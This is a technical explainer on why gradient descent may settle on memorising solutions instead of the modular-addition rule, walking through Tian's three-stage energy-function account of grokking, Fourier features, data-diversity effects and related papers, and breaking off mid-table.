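# Why Gradient Descent Can Settle on Memorising Solutions When Training Data Lacks Diversity

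## What does it mean for a network to memorise instead of learning the rule?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function reproduces a set of examples, and usually many different settings of the weights do this equally well. Memorising solutions are settings that store the examples one by one and fail on every new case of the same task. Structured, or generalising, solutions compute the rule behind the examples, so they also answer new cases correctly. Which kind a network ends up with depends heavily on its training data. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Yuandong Tian, 2025) gives a mathematical account of that dependence for small networks. In this account, training on sufficiently narrow data can only settle on a memorising solution.

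### A table with blanks

Researchers mostly study the question on small arithmetic tasks, because they know the rule exactly and can list every possible case. The standard task is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number M. Clocks work this way with M = 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. With M = 5, the numbers run from 0 to 4 and the whole task fits in a table of 25 cells, here with 15 filled in and ten left blank.

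| a + b mod 5 | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a = 0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | ? | 4 |
| **a = 1** | ? | ? | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **a = 2** | 2 | 3 | ? | 0 | ? |
| **a = 3** | ? | 4 | ? | 1 | 2 |
| **a = 4** | ? | ? | 1 | ? | 3 |

The filled cells are the training set, which includes 1 + 2 = 3 and 3 + 4 = 2, since 7 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The experimenter holds out the blank cells, such as 2 + 4 = 1, to test the network. These held-out cells are also called the test or validation set.

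The task is harder for a network than for a reader, because the numbers enter as bare symbols. In Tian's set-up, the input is a row of 2M entries, all zero except for two 1s, one marking the first number and one marking the second. For the pair (1, 2) with M = 5, the row is 01000 00100. This code doesn't show that 3 lies between 2 and 4. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, compared the task to a Sudoku, because the network can learn what a symbol is only from how it combines with the others.

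### How training moves the weights

For each input the network produces M scores, one per possible answer, and the highest score is its answer. The loss measures how far these outputs are from the correct ones, averaged over the training cells. A common choice is cross-entropy, which turns the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. The loss is ln 5, about 1.61, if the network spreads its probability evenly over five answers, and about 0.01 if it gives every correct answer a probability of 0.99.

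Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. At each step it computes, for every weight w, how fast the loss L would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a little in the opposite direction:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The factor η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Training repeats this thousands or even millions of times.

In a loss landscape, each point is a setting of the weights, and the height of the ground there is the loss. Training moves downhill. The global minimum is the lowest point in the whole landscape. A local minimum is a point from which no small change lowers the loss, even if there is lower ground elsewhere. Gradient descent uses only the slope at its current position, so it can stop in a local minimum. The basin of a minimum is the set of starting weights from which training reaches it. Starting weights are random, so the basin in which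 training begins depends partly on chance.

Descending the loss is the same as ascending its negative, so a minimum of the loss is a maximum of its negative. Papers use either term, and "optimum" covers both. Tian uses "maxima" because, in that analysis, each neuron's weights follow gradient ascent on a quantity called the energy function.

Yongding Tian (a different Tian), Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, describe low-loss regions as long connected valleys instead of separate bowls. A network can also get every training cell right without being at a minimum, since the correct answer only needs the highest score. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained 20 networks on addition modulo 31 and examined a stretch of 7,500 updates during which every network had perfect training accuracy and the loss varied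 by less than 8%. Over that stretch, accuracy on the held-out cells rose from zero to above 90%. Their training method takes steps of fixed length however gentle the slope, so plain gradient descent might well change the weights less. Even so, a flat training curve is weak evidence that the weights have stopped changing.

### Why the training loss cannot tell the two apart

A lookup table is easy to build by hand from hidden neurons, the units between input and output. The neuron for cell (1, 2) has a weight of 1 from "first number is 1", a weight of 1 from "second number is 2", and a threshold of 1.5, so it responds only when both are present. A strong connection then raises the score of answer 3. Fifteen such neurons reproduce the training set above, and stronger connections bring the loss as close to zero as one likes. No neuron responds to the blank cell (2, 4), so all five scores are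 zero and the answer is a guess.

A network can also be built to follow the rule. It places the five numbers around a circle, 72 degrees apart, and adds them by turning. To add 2 and 4, it turns 144 degrees and then 288. The total is 432 degrees, a full circle plus 72, which is the position of 1. The same computation works for all 25 cells, including the blank ones.

The two constructions fit the training cells equally well. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses three cells of this table, (1, 2), (1, 4) and (3, 4), to show that a lookup table and the addition rule can both have zero loss on them, though only the rule extends to (2, 4). The ten blank cells can be filled in 5¹⁰ ways, nearly ten million, and a network that computes any one of the completed tables can have the same training loss as a network that adds. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*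 (2025) points out that the task is a finite and complete list of cases with no probability distribution behind it, so any hypothesis that fits the training cells can look plausible at first. If gradient descent reaches the rule, something other than a perfect fit has to favour it.

One possible reason a network memorises a small training set is that this can take fewer neurons than learning the rule. Tian proves, under assumptions that include complex-valued weights, that 2M − 2 hidden neurons are enough for the rule, whereas storing every pair separately takes M². For M = 97, that is 192 neurons against 9,409. But a lookup table only has to cover the pairs in the training set. With M = 5 and five training pairs, it needs five neurons, fewer than the eight Tian's construction needs for the rule. Gradient descent does not select solutions by their number of neurons, so this comparison alone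 doesn't show which one it will reach.

Networks have enough capacity to act as large lookup tables. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels in image collections with random ones, which left no relationship to learn. With unchanged training settings, the networks still fitted the training images perfectly. On new images from a ten-class collection, their error was 90%, the same as random guessing. Yet the same kinds of network do well on new images when the labels are true, so the ability to memorise everything evidently does not force a network to do so. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats the contrast between these results as a puzzle.

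### Grokking

In small arithmetic tasks, a network can go from memorising to learning the rule within a single training run. Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 and called it grokking, meaning generalisation long after the network has fitted its training set. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on half of the cells in the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out cells improved very little for the first 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up.

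The effect is easy to reproduce but not guaranteed. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained a simple two-layer network on addition modulo 97 with 20% of the pairs. The network fitted all the training pairs by step 1,000 and passed 99% accuracy on the held-out pairs at step 33,000. When they repeated the experiment with five random starts, one run needed 212,000 steps and another had not generalised after 400,000. In experiments by Power and colleagues, a network trained on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 had not generalised by the end of training, even with 95% of the table in the training set.

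In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed a network that had grokked addition modulo 113 from 30% of the pairs. The network placed each number on a circle using sines and cosines, combined them with the trigonometric formulas for the sum of two angles, and gave the highest score to the answer at the resulting position. It did this at five frequencies, which correspond to five circles with different step sizes. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss sharply, while deleting everything else lowered it.

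A Fourier feature is a neuron whose weights follow a cosine wave of one frequency over the M numbers. For M = 5 at the lowest frequency, the weights are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Theories of modular addition try to explain these features, but networks that generalise do not always have such a clean structure. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) found no clean circle in the codes that a small transformer, with about 12,000 weights, used for the digits, even in runs that generalised.

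Nanda and colleagues also traced when the circle appeared. The network memorised its training pairs in the first 1,400 passes over the data. By pass 9,400 it had built the Fourier solution, but its loss on the held-out pairs had stayed flat. The held-out loss dropped only afterwards, as the memorised part faded. So a network that seems only to have memorised its data may already be learning the rule. The fading depended on weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero during training. Without it or some similar pressure, their networks never generalised.

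### Three ways in which data can be poor

"Not enough data" can mean several things, and the difference matters for everything that follows.

The training set may contain too few examples. Three filled cells out of 25 do little to determine the rule, whichever three they are. Ootani trained the 12,000-weight transformer to compute a·b + c·d modulo 10, a task with 10,000 possible inputs. With about 8% of them in the training set, none of ten runs generalised. With 40%, the same model learned the task almost perfectly, so the earlier runs had lacked data, not capacity. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) reports memorisation with small training sets in another arithmetic task, on whole numbers written in base 6 or base 8. Every run fitted its training set within 1,500 steps, but runs with small training sets then improved slowly over tens of thousands of steps or never reached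 90% accuracy. The training-set size at which the outcome changes from memorising to generalising is called the critical dataset size.

Examples may also be missing at random. The table above has scattered blanks, but every row and column keeps at least two filled cells and every answer appears three times. Power and colleagues chose their training sets at random, and most later experiments use random training sets too. Random gaps are harmful mainly when there are very many of them, because a larger random sample soon includes cells from every part of the table.

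Examples may also be missing systematically. Suppose the experimenter blanks out every cell whose answer is 3. Twenty cells remain, five more than in the table above, but no training example has 3 as its answer. At the opposite extreme, the training set contains only the cells with answer 3: (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 0) and (4, 4). Collecting more examples of the same kind cannot fill either gap. In Tian's analysis, a large enough random sample preserves the structured features as optima, while a training set with a single answer leaves only memorising ones.

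A systematic gap can be much less obvious than a missing answer. Addition gives the same result in either order, so (a, b) and (b, a) are mirror images. Yongding Tian and colleagues trained a transformer on a random half of the addition table for M = 97, and it grokked. They then changed only how they chose the half, so that mirror images were either both in the training set or both held out. Held-out accuracy stayed low over ten runs. Both training sets had the same number of cells, but a random half contains at least one member of about three quarters of the mirror pairs, while the restricted half contains members of only half of them.

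A high test score can also hide the difference between memorising and learning the rule. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, wrote a simple program for two-digit addition that stores the single-digit steps it meets in training (two digits and a carry in, one digit and a carry out) and answers by chaining them. There are only 200 such steps. The program got every held-out sum right when a random fifth of the sums was held out, but none of the affected sums right when the training set lacked certain combinations of units digits. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) describes a related limit in neural networks, which is that matching fragments that behave alike generalises only within the combinations that the training data covers. A high score on randomly held-out examples is therefore good evidence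 against a plain lookup table, but it does not prove that the network has learned the whole rule.

### The puzzle

A shortage of neurons cannot explain why a network ends up with a lookup table. In one of Tian's experiments, on addition modulo 71, the network had 2,048 hidden neurons, and by the theorem 140 are enough to represent the rule. With weight decay, that network generalised after training on 40% of the pairs. But as Zhao notes, gradient descent need not find a compact Fourier solution just because one exists.

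Two explanations could account for why training stops at a lookup table when the data lacks diversity. The data may change the loss landscape so that the structured solution is no longer an optimum. Alternatively, the structured solution may still be an optimum, but the network reaches the memorising solution first and the gradient there is too small for it to leave. Longer training on the same data or a well-chosen perturbation should be enough if the second explanation is right, but longer training would be useless under the first.

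## How can one training objective reward both the rule and the lookup table?

In Tian's account, the training data determines which features are maxima of the energy function, a quantity distinct from the training loss that each hidden neuron climbs during part of training. *Li2* (Tian, 2026), the version of the analysis in the ICLR conference proceedings, divides training into three stages: lazy, independent and interactive. The energy function governs the independent stage, and its formula is derived from the lazy stage.

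### Stage I: fitting the labels with random features

The network has a single hidden layer with K neurons, and its output is

Ŷ = σ(XW)V

Each row of X encodes one training pair as 2M entries with two 1s. Each column of W holds one neuron's incoming weights, M of them for the first number and M for the second. For the pair (a, b), a neuron adds its weight for a to its weight for b and then applies the activation function σ, which is σ(x) = x² in the main theorems. V holds the outgoing weights, which turn the K activations into M scores.

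F is σ(XW), the table of activations, with one row per training pair and one column per neuron. Y is the table of correct answers, with a 1 in the column of the right answer and 0 elsewhere. The loss is half the sum of squared differences between Y and FV. Tian centres both tables by subtracting each column's average over the training pairs, and in the formulas below Y and F are the centred tables.

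All weights start at random, so each neuron initially responds to an arbitrary mixture of pairs. The output layer can still fit the labels. Tian's experiment on addition modulo 71 uses 2,048 hidden neurons and 2,016 training pairs, so each possible answer has 2,048 output weights with which to match 2,016 scores. Finding those weights is ordinary linear regression. Gradient descent does it quickly while the hidden weights barely change, which is why this is called lazy learning. The resulting network works as a lookup table, although no single neuron represents a single pair.

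The hidden weights barely move at first because their training signal has to pass back through V. The gradient that reaches the hidden activations is

G = (Y − FV)Vᵀ

that is, the current error multiplied by the outgoing weights. When those weights are random, G is noise. But V starts to grow in proportion to FᵀY, which records how strongly each neuron's activation goes together with each answer. The predictions are still close to zero at this point, so the error is close to Y. Multiplying the two gives, after a short time t,

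G ≈ t · Y Yᵀ F

plus terms that are small if the outgoing weights started small. The hidden layer now receives information about the labels.

As the fit improves, the error and G both shrink, and G goes to zero if there is no weight decay. Weight decay of strength η keeps the output layer slightly short of a perfect fit. Under further assumptions, the gradient that remains is again proportional to Y Yᵀ F, with η as a factor.

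Two of Tian's experiments test this part of the derivation. In the first, V starts at exactly zero, which removes the noise term and should make the hidden layer learn sooner. It did for M = 41, 89 and 127, and the speed-up reached tenfold in deeper networks with little data. In the second, Tian replaced gradient descent on V with the exact regression solution at every step. The networks still grokked, sooner than the ordinary ones for M = 41, 89 and 127 and later for M = 23. So the hidden layer can learn its features even when the output layer is always fully fitted to the current activations.

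### Stage II: each neuron climbs its own energy

The column of Y Yᵀ F that belongs to neuron j is Y Yᵀ σ(Xwⱼ), where wⱼ is that neuron's weight vector. No other neuron appears in it. As long as the gradient has this form, each neuron moves as if it were alone with the training data. Tian's Theorem 1 identifies the motion as gradient ascent on

E(w) = ½ ‖Yᵀ σ(Xw)‖²

The proof takes one line: differentiating E gives exactly the update that backpropagation computes from Y Yᵀ σ(Xw).

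The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so E is half a sum of M squares, one for each possible answer. The number squared for answer h is the sum, over the training pairs whose answer is h, of the neuron's activation minus its average activation. A neuron has high energy if it responds more to pairs with some answers than others. If its total activation is the same for every answer, and the answers are equally common, its energy is zero.

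Doubling all the weights of a squaring neuron multiplies its energy by 16, so without a limit on the weights, training could keep increasing the energy forever. Tian therefore fixes the length of every weight vector at 1, as a stand-in for weight decay. The question is then how to distribute a neuron's fixed amount of weight to maximise its energy.

Squaring, or some other nonlinearity, is necessary. In the complete addition table, the pairs with a given answer contain every number once in first place and once in second place. A linear neuron only adds its two weights, so its outputs over those pairs sum to the same total for every answer, and its energy is zero whatever the weights are. Squaring the sum adds a product of the two weights, and that product depends on which numbers are paired.

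The energy measures how strongly one neuron's activation is related to the labels, whereas the loss measures how well all the neurons together predict the labels through V. Low loss therefore doesn't require high energy. At the end of the lazy stage, the loss can be close to zero while most neurons still have nearly random weights.

### A stored pair against a wave

Suppose M = 5 and the training set contains all 25 pairs. A neuron that stores the pair (1, 2) has weight 1/√2 for "first number is 1", weight 1/√2 for "second number is 2", and zero elsewhere. Its activation is 2 on the pair (1, 2), 0.5 on the eight pairs that share one of the two numbers, and 0 on the other sixteen. A single-frequency neuron has weight cos(72° · m)/√5 for the number m in either position. Both weight vectors have length 1. The table gives each neuron's total activation over the five pairs with each answer.

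| | Answer 0 | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neuron storing (1, 2)** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.40 |
| **Single-frequency neuron** | 2 | 1.31 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.31 | 1.25 |

The storing neuron's totals average 1.2, with one answer 0.8 above the average and the other four 0.2 below it, so half the sum of the squared deviations is 0.40. The single-frequency neuron's totals are 1 + cos(72° · h), which deviate from their average by 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so half the sum of the squared deviations is 1.25.

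The wave has higher energy than the stored pair because it helps to predict every answer, while the stored pair only separates answer 3 from the rest. The gap widens with M because each additional answer adds a term to the wave's energy, but the storing neuron still singles out only one. In general, the wave's energy is M/4 (for odd M) and the stored pair's is (1 − 1/M)/2. At M = 71 these are 17.75 and 0.49, a ratio of 36, compared with about 3 at M = 5.

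Tian gives the wave's energy as M/16 instead of the correct M/4 because the proof expands (u + v)² with a cross term of uv rather than 2uv. Restoring the 2 doubles the part of each total that varies with the answer, which multiplies the energy by four. The error scales all the maxima in the theorem equally, so their positions and relative heights don't change. The argument depends only on the ratio between two energies, since a common factor changes only how fast the neurons climb. That ratio is valid only if both energies come from the same formula. At M = 5, M/16 is 0.31, which would wrongly put the wave below the stored pair if the pair's energy came from the corrected formula.

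### Why the waves are the only peaks

Tian's Theorem 2 shows that, for the complete table of M² pairs, with squaring neurons and weight vectors of length 1, the only local maxima of the energy are features built from the representations of the group. For addition modulo an odd number, these are single-frequency waves. A stored pair, which has less energy than a wave, is therefore not a separate local maximum where a neuron might get stuck.

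The reason is easiest to see by splitting a neuron's weights into waves. Any list of M numbers is a constant plus a sum of waves, and for odd M there are (M − 1)/2 different frequencies: two for M = 5 and 35 for M = 71. Let pₖ be the share of the neuron's squared weight at frequency k. If the weights for the first and second number are equally strong at each frequency, then

E = (M/4) · Σ pₖ²

and any imbalance between them only lowers the energy. The shares add up to at most 1, so the sum of their squares is largest when a single frequency has everything. A neuron that divides its weight equally between two frequencies has only half the maximum energy, and shifting a little weight from either one to the other is an improvement. At a pure wave the reverse is true. Moving a small share ε to another frequency costs about 2ε and gains only ε², so each frequency has its own peak with lower ground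 in between.

A stored pair is as far from a pure wave as it can be, because a single spike contains all frequencies in equal amounts. At M = 5, its two frequencies have shares of 0.4 each, and the constant part has the remaining 0.2 but contributes nothing to the energy. The formula gives 1.25 × (0.16 + 0.16) = 0.40, as before. Shifting the weights slightly towards either frequency raises the energy, so with the complete table a storing neuron is not at a local maximum.

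Each peak is a flat ridge rather than a single point, because sliding a wave along the numbers leaves its energy unchanged. When M is even, one peak is the alternating pattern +1, −1, +1, …, which distinguishes even answers from odd ones and has twice the energy of the other waves.

Theorem 2 covers other groups as well as addition. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third, with a neutral element and a way to undo every element. A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For addition modulo 5, one representation assigns each number m the matrix for a rotation by 72m degrees. The cosine weights of a single-frequency neuron are entries of these rotation matrices.

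A representation is irreducible if it does not split into smaller ones that work independently. A pair of circles turning at different speeds also represents addition modulo 5, but it splits into two single circles, and only single circles are irreducible (among representations with real entries). Each peak of the energy corresponds to one irreducible representation. When the order of the inputs matters, as with shuffles of a deck of cards, some irreducible representations need larger matrices, and their peaks are lower.

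Theorem 2 lists where a neuron can end up but does not prove that a neuron with random starting weights gets to one of those places. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a closely related network, which also uses squaring neurons and the complete table but has cross-entropy as its loss. Each neuron again climbs an energy, and with probability one it ends on a single irreducible representation, because only a negligible set of starting weights leads to saddle points, where the climb could stall. In groups where order does not matter, the frequency that is dominant in a neuron at the start remains, while the others die out exponentially fast. The proof simplifies the loss by treating all scores as close to zero, and He, Wang and colleagues show that the simplified path stays close to the true one only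 for a limited time.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains why waves form from the training examples alone, without assuming a Fourier structure beforehand. Adding a fixed number shifts every number around the circle by the same amount. Waves are the patterns that keep their shape under all such shifts, apart from a change of phase. Therefore, when the starting weights are small, each frequency inside a neuron grows without mixing with the others in the leading terms of the gradient.

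### From single waves to the whole table

Tian's Theorem 3 shows that a network whose features are waves can reproduce the centred labels exactly, provided that the neurons include enough different features for every irreducible representation and that the output layer has no weight decay. For modular addition, this is the construction with 2M − 2 complex-valued neurons.

At each frequency, the output layer can form a wave that is highest at the correct answer. When the waves at all frequencies are added up, they interfere, reinforcing each other at the correct answer and cancelling at every other one. Reproducing the labels exactly takes every frequency, but giving the correct answer the highest score can take fewer. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used just five.

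He and colleagues derive what a wide network computes when its frequencies and phases are spread evenly over the neurons. Apart from a constant, the scores are proportional to 2 for the correct answer, a + b, and 1 for each of a + a and b + b. For 1 + 2 modulo 5, answer 3 gets 2, while answers 2 and 4 get 1 each. The scores for these two wrong answers come from squaring each input's own weight, and they are too low to change the network's answer.

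Tian's theorem uses complex weights because it describes the peaks using only waves whose phases for the first and second number mirror each other. With real weights, such neurons can supply the cosine of the angle for a + b but not the sine, and answers 2 (144°) and 3 (216°) have the same cosine. Tian says that small changes to the weights in the last stage of training remove the problem. But the restriction on phases is unnecessary. Repeating the calculation for M = 5 with arbitrary phases gives totals of 1 + cos(72° · h + φ + ψ), where φ and ψ are the phases for the two numbers, and the energy is M/4 whatever they are. Neurons with other phases are therefore equally good peaks, and they supply the sine. Eight real neurons per frequency are enough, or 280 for M = 71. In the networks that He and colleagues trained, the two phases were independent of each other.

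### Stage III: neurons start to interact

If the neurons train independently, many will end up at the same frequency. Tian compares this to collecting coupons. With 35 equally likely frequencies, it takes about 145 neurons on average to cover every frequency. A network with 2,048 neurons has far more than that, but a narrow one may miss some frequencies.

Once features have formed, the hidden activations are no longer random and the gradient changes in two ways. First, it shifts towards missing features. When the network has learned some frequencies, the remaining error contains only the others. Tian's Theorem 7 shows that the energy then has peaks only at the missing frequencies, so a neuron that has not yet converged on a feature can only converge on a missing one.

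Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, give a similar account of networks whose weights all start very small. Each inactive neuron separately climbs a utility function, which measures how well its output matches the part of the target that the network does not yet predict. The first neuron to grow large lowers the loss, which changes the utility for all the others. The loss falls in steps, and in modular addition each step adds a frequency. Their account approximates gradient descent, and they prove convergence only for a much simpler type of network. It does show that neurons can climb separately without the network first fitting its training set on random features. Tian argues that the lazy stage must come first because it makes the gradient meaningful, but the early formula t · Y Yᵀ F appears as soon as the output weights begin to move, long before the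 fit is complete.

The other change is repulsion between similar neurons. In the exact gradient, the matrix

B = (FᵀF + ηI)⁻¹

multiplies the activations, where I is the identity matrix. It adds a multiple Bⱼₗ of neuron l's activations to the gradient of neuron j. Tian's Theorem 6 gives the sign of that multiple. It is negative when the two neurons respond alike, after discounting what the rest of the hidden layer already accounts for. Similar neurons therefore subtract from each other's gradients, which should push them apart.

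Xu (2026), in *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in*, repeated Tian's experiment on addition modulo 71 with the same 2,048 neurons and 2,016 training pairs, using 15 random starts, and reproduced all the main features. Training accuracy reached 100% by epoch 25 (an epoch is one pass over the training set). With weight decay, accuracy on the held-out pairs passed 50% at a median of epoch 102; without weight decay, it never did. The gradient at the hidden layer peaked around epoch 50, after the network had fit the training data but before it generalised, as expected from the three stages. The overlap between the activations of different neurons stayed below 4%, compared with up to 8% in Tian's runs.

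In five of the runs, Xu also tested the repulsion theorem on the 200 most similar pairs of neurons. The median share of pairs for which the predicted sign was correct rose from 86.5% at epoch 50 to 98.5% at epoch 300. In a single run with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, the predicted sign was correct for all pairs by epoch 500.

We can learn little about training from these percentages, because the sign rule is an algebraic identity that holds for any table of activations, random or trained. To save computation, Xu measured the similarity of two neurons with a projection P built from all the neurons, whereas the theorem's projection leaves out the two being compared. The rule is still an identity with this P, because FᵀPF = η(I − ηB). The similarity of two different neurons j and l is therefore exactly −η²Bⱼₗ, and its sign is always opposite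 to that of Bⱼₗ. The mismatches must come from rounding errors or from the code.

In a more informative measurement, Xu found that the median similarity among the 200 closest pairs rose from 0.20 at epoch 50 to 0.64 at epoch 300. The closest neurons therefore became more alike during training, despite any repulsion between them. Some crowding is unavoidable when 2,048 neurons share 35 frequencies, about 58 neurons to each. But Xu did not test Theorem 7, and nobody has yet shown that repulsion spreads the features out in this network.

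### Two kinds of memorisation

The three stages allow two kinds of memorisation. One occurs in the lazy stage, when the output layer fits the labels using random features. The hidden neurons have not yet converged, and they will go on to learn features if enough gradient still reaches them. This memorisation comes before grokking. Tian prefers to call it overfitting, and describes grokking as a switch from overfitting to generalisation.

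A network can also memorise after its hidden neurons have learned. In this case, the neurons have climbed the energy function to a peak that is a feature responding to particular training pairs. No such peak exists when the network trains on the complete table. But the energy depends on the training pairs through X and Y, so removing pairs changes its shape, and the same formula can then have such a peak. Tian's Theorem 4 deals with random samples, and Theorem 5 with training sets that cover only one answer.

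The two cases look the same from outside but need different remedies. A network stuck in the lazy stage needs a stronger gradient at its hidden layer, which weight decay helps provide. A network whose neurons sit on memorising peaks gains nothing from climbing faster on the same data. Tian therefore warns against reading too much into the absence of grokking. Training may be stuck in the lazy stage, feature learning may have ended on features that do not generalise, or the network may have generalised so early that no delay was visible.

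Inspecting the hidden weights could distinguish the two kinds of memorisation, since the weights should still be close to their random starting values in the lazy case and concentrated on particular pairs in the other. The difference may be less clear in real networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also describes grokking in three stages, but in its account weight decay removes unwanted frequencies from a Fourier representation that already exists in a perturbed form. If so, a network that has so far only memorised would contain more of the rule than Tian's random features suggest.

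### Where the derivation applies

The energy function is quite general, since its derivation does not depend on what the inputs are. However, the list of its peaks requires the structure of a group, and nothing comparable exists for ordinary images or text. Tian also worked out the theory only for two-layer networks, but sketched an extension to deeper ones and trained some with up to four layers. Their lowest layer still learned waves, but the waves were distorted and training took longer.

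The separate climbs depend on an approximation that holds while the hidden weights are nearly random. Late in the lazy stage, Tian needs different neurons' activations to be almost uncorrelated, so that B is close to a multiple of the identity. The small overlaps that Tian and Xu measured only partly support this. With 2,048 neurons and 2,016 training pairs, the neurons' activations cannot all be linearly independent, although one of Tian's propositions assumes that they are. Many small overlaps can also add up to a large effect on B. The early formula is safer because it follows directly from the first movements of the output weights.

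The late gradient shrinks as neurons are added, and in the limit of infinite width the hidden layer never leaves the lazy stage. Tian's results therefore apply to networks that are wide, but not too wide. They also do not predict how long each stage lasts, so they are not enough to determine whether a network will reach the independent stage within a given training run.

Finally, Theorem 2 shows that the energy favours the rule when the data contains the complete table, which leaves no unseen pairs to generalise to. Any claim about generalisation depends on how many of those peaks remain when cells are missing.

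## What happens when training examples are missing at random?

The waves are still peaks of the energy function when random cells are missing, provided that enough cells remain. Under Tian's Theorem 4, roughly M log M training pairs are enough, out of M² in the complete table. This fraction, log(M)/M, shrinks as M grows.

| M | Pairs in the table | M log M | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **23** | 529 | 72 | 0.14 |
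| **71** | 5,041 | 303 | 0.06 |
| **127** | 16,129 | 615 | 0.04 |

The theorem does not specify a constant factor, so the table shows how the data requirement scales but can't be used to work out how much data a given network needs. If the constant were 5, for example, the fraction for M = 127 would be 19% instead of 4%.

Each answer belongs to M pairs in the complete table, so a random sample of M log M pairs has about log M pairs per answer, or roughly five when M = 127. Random samples also start to include every answer at about this size. The expected number of answers with no training pairs is about one at M log M pairs and about 1/M at twice that size.

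### Noise against slope

The proof treats the missing pairs as noise. If the experimenter keeps each pair with probability p, a neuron's total activation for one answer is a sum over about pM pairs instead of M. Dividing by p makes the total correct on average, but it still fluctuates, typically by a proportion of about 1/√(pM). Tian bounds the combined effect of these fluctuations on the energy. With probability at least 1 − δ, their relative size e is at most a constant times √(log(M/δ)/(pM)), plus a smaller term. The logarithm appears because the bound must hold for all frequencies at once.

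The other half of the argument is the slope around a peak. Moving a small share ε of a neuron's weight from its own frequency to another one lowers the full-table energy in proportion to Mε/d. Here d is the size of the matrices in the representation, which is 1 for modular addition. Noise of relative size e can raise the energy by at most about Meε. The move therefore still leads downhill as long as e is smaller than 1/d. Putting in the bound on e and using n = pM² for the number of training pairs gives the condition

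n ≳ d² · M · log(M/δ)

Groups whose representations need 2 × 2 matrices have gentler slopes, so the condition asks for four times as much data.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The noise may be smaller than the bound, so the peaks may survive with fewer pairs, and the theorem does not give a number of pairs at which they disappear. The proof also covers only transfers of weight between frequencies. It assumes that the weights for the first and second number keep the same shape and strength, so it does not rule out that a mismatch between them could raise the energy.

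The proof has a gap even for transfers between frequencies, because it writes the noisy energy as a function of the frequency shares alone. A neuron with a share ε at a second frequency has weights of size √ε there, and on incomplete data the energy also contains terms proportional to √ε, which outweigh everything proportional to ε when ε is tiny. These terms cancel in the complete table, but removing the single pair (0, 0) at M = 5 brings them back. The cosine neuron from the earlier comparison can then gain energy by subtracting a little of the second frequency from its weights. So a pure wave is generally not an exact peak on incomplete data, though with a large enough sample there is still a peak close by, at a slightly distorted wave.

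### Where generalisation sets in

Tian tested the scaling by training networks of 2,048 hidden neurons on random subsets of different sizes and averaging the results over 20 random starts. The tasks included addition modulo primes and composite numbers, and product groups, in which the network might add one component modulo 4 and another modulo 7. Other tasks used groups in which the order of the inputs matters. Accuracy on the held-out pairs jumped from about 0 to about 1 over a narrow range of training fractions. That range moved to smaller fractions as M grew, staying close to the curve log(M)/M.

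Because the constant is free, the shape of the curve is the evidence for the theorem. The experiment also measured accuracy at the end of training, which depends on more than whether the peaks exist.

*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a rival scaling law for nearly the same network, with squaring neurons but cross-entropy loss. It proves that about M^(5/3) random pairs, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for a network to generalise if it fits its training pairs by a wide margin without any large weights. This is a fraction M^(−1/3) of the table, or 0.35, 0.24 and 0.20 for the three values of M above. The paper's experiments on six primes from 113 to 613 support this scaling.

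The two theorems are compatible because both give sufficient conditions and they answer different questions. Tian asks whether the structured peaks exist, while Mohamadi and colleagues ask when every well-fitting network with small weights must generalise. However, the two curves give different predictions of where accuracy jumps. Between M = 113 and M = 613, log(M)/M falls by a factor of four, while M^(−1/3) falls by a factor of less than two. A test over a wide range of M could distinguish them, whatever the constants are.

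Mohamadi and colleagues also prove that small samples are sufficient because the network learns features. While its hidden layer has barely changed, a network treats the numbers as interchangeable labels, and it must see a constant fraction of all pairs to reach a low squared error on the whole table, however large M is. The proof covers only squared error, and they point out that a network with a large squared error can still give its highest score to the right answer.

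### Stable but not the best

Missing pairs disturb the waves and also raise the energy of neurons that store examples. On the complete table for M = 5, the neuron storing (1, 2) has an energy of 0.40 and the single-frequency neuron has 1.25. On the earlier training set of 15 pairs, they have 0.90 and 0.62, so the storing neuron now has the higher energy. The single-frequency neuron loses energy because fewer pairs contribute to its totals. The storing neuron gains energy because many of the pairs that share a number with (1, 2) are missing. In the complete table, those pairs add activation to the other four answers, so answer 3 stands out more without them.

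The effect is much stronger in larger tables. The next table lists the energy formula's values for three kinds of neuron at M = 127, averaged over random training sets. The last kind puts all its weight on one number in one position, such as 5 as the first number.

| Share of pairs in the training set | Single-frequency neuron | Neuron storing one pair | Neuron for one number |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 31.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
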